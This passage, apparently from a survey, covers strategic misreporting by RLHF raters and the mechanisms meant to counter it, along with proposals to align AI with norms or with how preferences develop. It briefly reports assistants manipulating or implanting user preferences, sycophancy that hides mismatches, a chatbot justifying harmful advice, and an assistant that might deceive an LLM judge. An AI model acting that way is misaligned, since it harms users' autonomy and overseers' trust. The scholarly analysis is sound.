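Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer wants the highest average reward across raters. In one of their examples, with feature names invented here, one rater values only clarity and the other only humour. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on humour. If both raters report honestly, A wins with a total reward of 1 to B's 0.75. If the first rater claims to dislike humour as much as she likes clarity, the two reports about humour cancel out, and B wins by 0.75 to 0.5. Her misreport raises her own true reward by 0.25 and lowers the other rater's by 0.5.

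A single rater who misreports can do far more harm when there are more features. The paper shows that, under one existing method for combining diverse preferences, one rater's misreporting can reduce the average reward from nearly the best possible to nearly zero.

Full protection against misreporting can also greatly reduce the average reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward in the worst case. That is 20% with five raters and 2.5% with 40, the size of InstructGPT's team. A dictatorial rule, for example, gives one rater his favourite answer even if that answer is worth 1 to him and nothing to anyone else, while another answer is worth almost 1 to everybody. The paper is theoretical and does not measure how much accuracy a real model would lose.

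Its proposed compromise, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, is only approximately strategyproof. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate, the reward that makes a rater's choices most probable.) It has three steps:

1. Fit a separate reward function to each rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, find the range in which the median of the raters' weights could lie, given those margins.
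3. Choose the policy that does best if the true medians are the least favourable ones in that range.

If d is the number of features and n the number of comparisons per rater, the guarantees are roughly

gain from lying ≤ c₁ × √(d/n)

average reward given up ≤ c₂ × √(d/k) + c₃ × k × √(d/n)

where c₁ and c₃ are larger when the raters' comparisons cover the possible answers poorly. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the limit on what a liar can gain. Extra raters shrink the first part of the loss but increase the second. A developer who doubles the number of raters needs four times as many comparisons from each, or eight times as many in total, just to keep the second part where it was.

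The method also assumes that a policy can set every feature independently of the others, which is doubtful for features such as length and detail. More seriously, the proof assumes that the median is close to the average when there are many raters. This is true if preferences are spread symmetrically, but not in general. Suppose nine in ten raters slightly dislike a feature, with a weight of −0.05, and the rest give it a weight of 1. The average is +0.055, so including the feature would do more good than harm. The median is −0.05 however many raters the developer hires, so the method leaves the feature out.

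*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) gets full strategyproofness by discarding the strength of preferences. Its rule counts only which of two answers each rater prefers on each question, so overstating a preference achieves nothing. Zhou's theorem doesn't apply because preferences in the paper's model are linear, so what a rater gains from one question doesn't depend on the answers to others.

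One version, called random dictatorship, picks a rater at random for each question and gives the answer she would choose. A single trained model can at least approximately reproduce its average effects. But random dictatorship would include the feature in the last example only one time in ten. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how badly it can do when a small group cares strongly. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers, the loss was limited because the raters' preferences did not follow this extreme pattern.

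In the same model, ordinary RLHF comes close to random dictatorship. The trained system chooses between two answers in proportion to the raters' choices on that pair, so the trick that worked in the Borda count fails. A rater can still gain by overstating her preference, unless raters always make the same choice on a given pair. Suppose her honest choice would be A 75% of the time, while the other four raters split evenly. The pooled share for A is then 55%, but it rises to 60% if she always picks A.

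### Payments and reputation

Another approach is to make lying costly. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects, charges each participant for the loss her report causes the others. In the example with clarity and humour, the first rater's lie gives her 0.75 instead of 0.5, but she must pay 0.5 for the other rater's loss. She ends up with 0.25 instead of the 0.5 she would have kept by telling the truth.

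*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Sun and colleagues that applies this idea to fine-tuning. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) also uses mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies such rules, to make honest reporting the best choice for raters. This is difficult in practice because a developer would have to express preferences in money and charge raters, whom it normally pays. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payment schemes often unrealistic.

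Payments can also reward honesty when nobody can check the answer. The survey mentions the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec proposed in 2004. Each rater gives an answer and predicts what others will say, and an answer earns more if it is more common than people predicted. Under the method's assumptions, honest answers earn the most on average. However, the payment has to exceed what the rater would gain by steering the model, which may be a lot for someone who owns shares in a recommended fund.

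Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, use influence as the reward instead of money. Each rater reports how likely it is that one answer will prove better than another. The system later learns which was better and updates the rater's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

where α sets how harshly the system punishes errors. Suppose a rater is 70% sure of an answer. If she reports 0.7, her expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she exaggerates and reports 1, it is 0.3. With α = 0.5 and many questions per round, an honest rater who starts with a weight of 1 has about 0.33 after ten rounds, while an exaggerating one has about 0.20.

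Hao and Duan prove that honesty is each rater's best strategy under this rule, and that over many rounds the pooled feedback becomes, on average, about as accurate as that of the best single rater. Neither the mean nor the median guarantees this. In their model the median isn't even strategyproof, because they assume raters want influence for its own sake. Each rater therefore wants her report to be the median, and all the reports may converge on an arbitrary number. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that real raters care about what the final system does.

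The rule also needs a fact to check raters' answers against. In Hao and Duan's later paper, drivers judge statements about traffic, and road sensors show afterwards who was right. There is no similar way to check whether an answer was too long or a joke was funny.

### Limiting the damage

Some raters may deliberately misreport their preferences to sabotage a system or promote a cause, and this false data can change a trained model's behaviour. A small payment or a loss of reputation may not deter them, so developers also need defences that work whatever a rater's motives are.

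Robust aggregation limits how far any report can move the result. Whatever the last of the five raters says about length, the median stays between 4 and 5. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) studies a version for many features at once. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. Each rater pulls on this point with the same force, however far away her report is, so even a colluding minority cannot move it wherever they like, as a single liar can with a mean.

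It is not strategyproof, though. In a simple example, a rater who lies gets a result about 13% closer to what she wants, and in contrived cases the gain is unlimited. El-Mhamdi and colleagues think strong incentives to lie are unlikely in practice, because they arise only when a rater's preferences fall in very particular places. They also warn of a vicious circle in which raters put more and more of their influence into the most divisive issue and neglect the rest.

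Other researchers change the training. Kleine Buening and colleagues mention methods by Mandal, Bukharin and others that are designed to learn a good policy even when someone has corrupted a certain fraction of the data. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends modelling disagreement among raters explicitly, so that nobody can exploit an average, and collecting more from raters than a choice between two answers.

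A developer can find unreliable raters by repeating a question with the answers in the opposite order, or by looking for a rater who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. These checks catch carelessness better than lying, since a liar can be consistent. Another standard method, the Dawid-Skene model, treats the correct answers as unknown and estimates each rater's reliability from agreement among raters, so an honest person with unusual tastes can look unreliable. Hao and Duan also prove that weights of this kind can fail to identify the most accurate rater when raters are strategic.

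A simpler defense is to cap the number of comparisons each rater can supply. If 99 raters supply 10 comparisons each and one supplies 990, that rater provides half the data. A limit of 20 comparisons per person reduces that rater's share to 2%. The cap depends on knowing which accounts belong to the same person, because someone with many accounts counts as many raters.

### Honest reports of changed preferences

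Raters who misreport their preferences influence the system without changing what they want, whereas in most of the other cases a system or its developer influences people. The rater who reports 23 paragraphs still wants 8, so a developer can learn his real preference by removing his reason to lie.

A strategyproof method would not help if an assistant had persuaded him to want 23, because he would then report 23 honestly and the method would accept his report. One such rater would have little effect on the median, but an assistant can talk to all of them. If it persuaded the raters who wanted 5, 6 and 8 paragraphs to want 23, the median would be 23 even though every rater reported honestly.

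Reputation weights can help when an assistant has changed what people believe. Savers who wrongly think that a fund cannot lose money will predict its performance badly and lose influence once the fund falls. But savers who have acquired a taste for risk may still predict its performance well, in which case they would keep their influence.

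## Proposals to align AI with norms or with how preferences are formed

A system can satisfy a person's honestly reported preferences and still serve her badly, because hardship or an earlier system may have produced those preferences. Some researchers therefore want AI to follow something other than people's current preferences, such as what people would want if they knew more, norms people have agreed on, or limits on how preferences may develop. OpenAI and Anthropic already use written rules of conduct to train their chatbots. Such proposals can make it harder for a chatbot to gain by winning over its user, but they give more power to whoever writes and interprets the rules, and to anyone who can change what the public will accept.

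### Adaptive and idealised preferences

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. People also tend to stop wanting what they cannot have, and Elster calls the result an adaptive preference. He distinguishes this from deliberately training oneself to want less. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to people living in poverty or under oppression. A woman whose family never let her study may not want to, in which case an AI assistant that satisfies her preferences will never suggest a course.

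Implanted preferences raise the same difficulty. If an assistant has given savers a taste for risk, a risky fund does satisfy them, but their satisfaction is poor evidence that the fund is good for them. But hard circumstances don't discredit every preference they shape. Giving up an impossible ambition can be wise, and an outsider who dismissed whatever poor people had learned to want would ignore most of what they say.

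The classic fix is to use the preferences a person would have if she were better informed and had thought more carefully. For example, if someone asks for box A because she wrongly thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, her idealised preference is for box B. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed a version of this idea for AI called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, and act where those predicted wishes agreed.

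Using informed preferences works for savers who wrongly think that a fund cannot lose money, since the facts would change their minds, but not for savers who know the odds and have come to enjoy the risk. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) therefore call informed preferences only a partial solution. When preferences change through drift, choice or adaptation to an addictive environment, the new ones are no better informed than the old.

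Someone also has to choose the idealising procedure. Suppose that under one procedure a saver sees fifty years of market returns and then meets people who lost their savings, while under another she meets the people first. She might prefer the fund after one and the deposit account after the other, even though she learned the same facts in both. More information cannot settle which procedure is right. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine how the prediction is made, but the AI would need some initial method to discover those wishes. No one could check the result against a real person, so a designer's own preferences could influence the prediction unnoticed.

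### Four assumptions about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether preferences should be the target at all. They call the usual approach to alignment "preferentist" and describe it as a cluster of four theses:

1. People act roughly so as to satisfy their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. A rational agent maximises expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by this standard.
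3. A system aligned with one person satisfies her preferences as fully as possible.
4. A system aligned with many people does the same for their combined preferences.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that a utility function cannot represent what people want, because some options cannot be ranked. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If the two options had equal utility for her, an extra $100 a year in the second country would decide her choice, but it probably wouldn't. A utility function gives each option a single number, so it must either rank the two options or treat them as equal.

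They would instead model how people construct preferences. A person judges options by several values, such as honesty or health, weighs these against each other where she can, and then decides. To separate values from mistakes, they suggest assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a machine needs normative assumptions before it can learn preferences from behaviour, and this could serve as one.

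The usual argument for maximising expected utility is that others can exploit an agent that doesn't rank all its options. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but cannot compare either with B. It might swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with an option it likes less than the one it started with. Following work by Thornley and Petersen, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues answer that the agent can protect itself by refusing any option worse than one it has already given up.

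An agent that leaves some options unranked may also have less reason to manipulate people. Suppose a chatbot earns 4 points for fulfilling a hard request and 9 for an easy one, but loses 1 point if it talks the user into the easy one. A chatbot that adds up its rewards across requests should persuade the user, because it would net 8 points instead of 4. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe an agent that compares two courses of events only if the user makes the same requests at the same times in both. It would fulfil each request as well as it could, but would not prefer that the user make the easy one. They say it is unclear how to build such agents at scale. The agent could also still change the user's requests as a side effect.

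"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" argues that matching one person's preferences fails as a general aim because her preferences change, differ between contexts and depend on other people. It proposes aligning a system with the norms of its role instead. A narrow tool should meet the standards of its task, and a general chatbot should meet those of a good assistant. Such an assistant admits when it is unsure what a person wants, informs her about a hard choice without pretending to know the best answer, and lets her values develop without manipulating them. It may also refuse to harm others.

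Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already does something like this. InstructGPT's raters judged whether answers were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they personally wanted them, so their choices were evidence about a standard. Roles also provide some of the facts missing from the comparison of Bob and Diana. A personal trainer's job includes encouraging exercise, but a video service's job doesn't include converting viewers to conspiracy theories. However, the trainer's role doesn't determine how hard they may push someone who wants to stay on the couch.

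The case for combining everybody's preferences often rests on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the AI obey the axioms of expected utility theory, share the same beliefs, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the axioms, and argue that comparing one person's utility with another's needs a moral justification that the theorem does not supply. Raters' reports may also be the wrong thing to add up. In an example from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories. If 90 users each gained 1 point and 10 writers each lost 5 (invented numbers), the total would be +40, and a model that followed the total would write the stories. A rule that gave copyright holders a veto would prevent this. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues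 also think it is politically unrealistic to expect any developer to build an AI that serves all of humanity impartially. They propose many systems, each governed by norms that the people it affects have negotiated.

Preferentism is common in research. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. Of these, 79% did not define values, 82% used preferences in their place, 87% relied on maximising utility, and 91% did not say whose values they meant. The sample exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because Smart, Ahmed and colleagues found the papers through citations to four works from the RLHF tradition, including Christiano and colleagues' paper and the InstructGPT paper. They also report that 53% of the papers treated values as static, but this figure is much less reliable, because pairs of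 annotators agreed on that question only 51% of the time, compared with 85.5% on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles.

### The best defence of preferences

A preferentist can accommodate many of these objections. Russell's broad sense of "preferences" covers fairness, promises and how an assistant treats a person. A set of utility functions can represent a person who cannot rank some options, if she counts as preferring one option to another only when all the functions favour it. The norms of a good assistant could then be preferences about assistants.

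Agreement on norms also depends on what people want, because people negotiating rules for a chatbot accept or reject them based on their own interests and values. If deprivation or manipulation has shaped those interests and values, it has shaped the agreement too. The woman who never expected to study may accept an assistant that never suggests studying. Defenders of agreed norms can reply that a fair agreement requires more than consent, because its principles must be ones that nobody could reasonably reject. But someone must then judge which objections are reasonable, much as someone must choose an idealising procedure.

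Respecting people's preferences protects them from others who claim to know better. Wright's patient refuses a treatment out of fear. A machine following a norm of good care could override her just as easily as a machine that inferred she "really" wanted the treatment, and her refusal is one of the few checks on either. The critique is therefore strongest against treating preferences as a complete objective, and much weaker against giving them authority. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function is reasonable for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, and that an assistant must still learn what each user prefers.

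### Controlling how preferences develop

*Constructive Alignment*, by Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, treats the development of preferences as the target of alignment. It divides preferences into four layers: momentary wants, practical goals, commitments that are part of a person's identity, and abstract values. All four change, partly through contact with technology. Their system tries to increase its estimate of a person's well-being, subject to limits on how it may change that person.

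The framework separates the system's choices from the design of the interaction, such as which options appear first. If reaching a rival shop through an assistant takes three extra steps, the resulting influence comes from the designer, and training the model differently would not remove it.

Besides its limits on the amount of influence, on factual errors and on later regret, the framework requires inner coherence. At each step t, the designer measures the disagreement D between a person's layers and requires that

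sum over all steps of γ^t × D(t) ≤ ε

where γ sets how much later conflict counts and ε is the conflict the designer tolerates. One suggested measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the layers recommend the same choices with the same probabilities. Suppose a woman's momentary wants favour watching videos over reading by 80% to 20%, while her values favour reading by the same margin. The divergence is then about 0.19. A system could reduce it to zero by helping her enjoy reading, or by persuading her that reading doesn't matter.

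The formula treats both changes alike. A limit on influence would too if it weighted the layers equally, since each change moves one layer by the same distance. *Constructive Alignment* gives an example in which a deeper commitment should take priority over a practical goal, but a designer would have to add that priority to the mathematics.

Under the remaining limit, empowerment, a system that is unsure what a person wants should keep that person's options open. For example, an assistant unsure whether Derek should become a poet might help him find an evening class before encouraging him to leave his job.

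Kanwal and Tran presented the framework at a workshop in January 2026, and *Constructive Alignment* appeared in the proceedings the following month. It reports no experiment and leaves open how to separate the layers, how to measure disagreement between them, which baseline to use and how much influence to tolerate. Two developers could therefore both claim to follow it while permitting very different amounts of influence. The system must also estimate well-being from behaviour, feedback and language, all of which it can affect.

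### When a whole society stops adapting

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated their model, in which assistants pull people towards their past values. The simulation had 1,000 people, each with values represented by a list of 60 numbers. In some runs, a sudden shock, such as a new technology, changed which values worked best. The researchers then counted the steps until people regained 90% of their earlier utility.

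Recovery took longer the more the assistants influenced their users. It slowed sharply when the strength of this influence, α, was above 0.25 and the assistants' learning speed, λ, was below 0.1. After an extreme shock, a population with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with α = 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants.

Sycophancy can keep people in this state by hiding the mismatch between them and their assistants. In the model, the probability that someone uses her assistant is

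e^(−γ(1 − s)d²)

where d is the distance between her values and the assistant's estimate of them, γ is now her sensitivity to that distance, and s is the degree of sycophancy. With γ = 5 and d = 0.5, she uses an honest assistant 29% of the time. If s is 0.8, she uses it 78% of the time, although the estimate is just as wrong.

The effect grows when institutions follow people's values. If κ is the speed at which they follow and w is the pull of experience on each person, society changes at a fraction

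1 / (1 + (κ / w) × (1 + α / λ))

of the speed that outside conditions alone would produce. When κ equals w, a society without assistants changes at half that speed. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, it changes at a sixth.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that assistants reduce their influence and update their estimates faster when a user falls behind. In their simulation, reducing influence alone was not enough, because an outdated estimate later pulled the user back. Like the lag, these results depend on the assumed equations. A real assistant would also need to identify which values suit current conditions. The researchers assume that society is moving in the right direction, but concede that older values might protect people when human rights are eroding.

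An extension of the model covers values written by a developer. Two groups live in conditions that favour values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. The first group settles at

w / (w + c + 2s)

where c is the pull of the developer's values and s is now the influence of each group on the other. The second group settles at the same distance below zero. If w and c are both 0.05 and the groups never meet, they settle at +0.5 and −0.5, so the developer has halved the difference between them. However, the model represents a developer's values as a single point. It cannot represent a rule that tells an assistant to respect both groups' views, which might pull people together much less.

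### Written rules for chatbots

In 2022, Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a method of training models on written principles. A model drafts an answer, criticises it against a principle and revises it, and the developer then trains the model on the revisions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents describing how their models should behave. According to Tomašev and colleagues, Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 weighs clear rules against judgement, because rules "fail to anticipate every situation" and can lead to poor outcomes when a model follows them rigidly.

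Anthropic's January 2026 constitution says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. Claude may appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it must not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing, the constitution says, something has probably gone wrong. Claude should also respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. It may let them rely on it in ways they would endorse on reflection, a standard based on idealised preferences.

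OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024 and revised several times since, forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda. In the 2025 versions, OpenAI lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as possible forms of steering. OpenAI also writes that people should be able to decide what they think and do, and tells the assistant not to flatter them. Some of the document's other rules are defaults that users, or companies building on the model, can change.

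These standards are broader than the EU's prohibition because they don't require significant harm. They would rule out the chatbot that hid its attempt to sell sponsored books. They work less well when a model doesn't classify its own influence as manipulative. The chatbot trained by Williams and colleagues, for example, justified harmful advice as good for the user, and a model that reasons this way would not identify anything to disclose.

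Companies check compliance mainly by testing their models' answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to test each principle in the Model Spec, and it also tests its models in simulated conversations. In a separate study, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere graded real conversations for their potential to disempower users. A reward model that scored helpful, honest and harmless answers highly did not steer Claude away from disempowering ones, which suggests that training a model on such principles may not prevent disempowerment.

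In most of these checks, the company that wrote the rules also chooses the tests and reports the results. Smart and colleagues say that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because of the claim that Constitutional AI is value-aligned, although nobody had independently evaluated the approach. Researchers also cannot tell from single answers whether the rules prevent preference shifts. To find out, they would have to follow users over time, as Ibrahim and colleagues did for three weeks, and compare models trained with and without a given rule.

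### Gathering values from the public

Developers can also ask the public what the rules should be. In Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had about 1,000 Americans propose principles and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the resulting principles. Tomašev and colleagues report that this model showed less bias across nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on standard benchmarks. This is evidence that public input need not make a model less capable, though it doesn't show whether the model manipulates people less.

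Moral graph elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues proposed in 2024, looks for values beneath people's opinions. It works as follows.

1. A chatbot asks a participant how a model should respond to a difficult request, such as a plea for advice about an abortion.
2. It questions her about what she would pay attention to in such a choice, and turns her answers into a short description of a value.
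3. Other participants read about someone who moved from one value to another and judge whether that person became wiser.
4. Their judgements become arrows in a graph, and the model follows the values that the arrows favour in each context.

In a trial with 500 Americans, 89% thought the resulting graph was fair, even if other participants did not judge their value the wisest. The method lets people recognise a value as better than their own without a designer having to rank values. But the interviewing chatbot can attribute to participants a value they do not hold, just as a robot in an assistance game can ask a leading question. Participants who like the chatbot's description may then adopt that value.

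Elicitation can affect preferences even when nobody intends it to. *Constructive Alignment* cites Kahneman and Tversky's finding that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Whoever words the questions, merges similar answers or discards unsuitable ones therefore has some control over how the public's values reach the model.

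### Who can manipulate the norms

Fixed norms remove the incentive to win a user's approval by changing her preferences. Suppose a rule forbids an assistant from encouraging unsuitable investments, and an independent judge scores its answers against it. The assistant gains nothing by giving a saver a taste for risk, because her approval does not affect the score. The rule works like a reward that depends on a default policy, which the agent's actions cannot change. The assistant may still gain by deceiving the judge, particularly if the judge is a language model that sees only the conversation.

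Raters have discretion in applying the rule, so they can also change what it means. If a company instructed them to read "unsuitable" narrowly, the trained model would recommend the fund more often, even though the published text stayed the same. Outsiders can compare the model's answers with the text, but they seldom see the raters' instructions.

Manipulation can also change the norms themselves by changing what people agree to. Suppose that 100 people vote on whether assistants may encourage risky investments, and that the rule changes if 60 agree. At first only 40 do. Over the next year, assistants describe investment funds in exciting terms, which the existing rule allows, and 25 more people acquire a taste for risk. The next vote is 65 to 35 in favour, so the rule changes. This can happen without any assistant planning it, and with everyone voting honestly. A system's behaviour can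 therefore still change its objective, though more slowly and less directly.

Requiring everyone's agreement would make such a change harder, since one person could block it. But it would also favor the existing rule, so the developer who wrote the first version would keep an advantage. Like ParetoUD, which often recommends inaction, a unanimity rule can block good changes as well as bad ones.

Publishing the rules and their revisions gives critics, competitors and governments a chance to object that a user alone with a persuasive chatbot does not have. An organiser could also randomly assign volunteers to use an assistant or go without one for some months before a vote, then compare the two groups' answers. A large difference would show that the assistants had influenced the vote, though not whether the influence was manipulative. This comparison will become harder if assistants become so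 common that people without one hear the same views from everyone around them.
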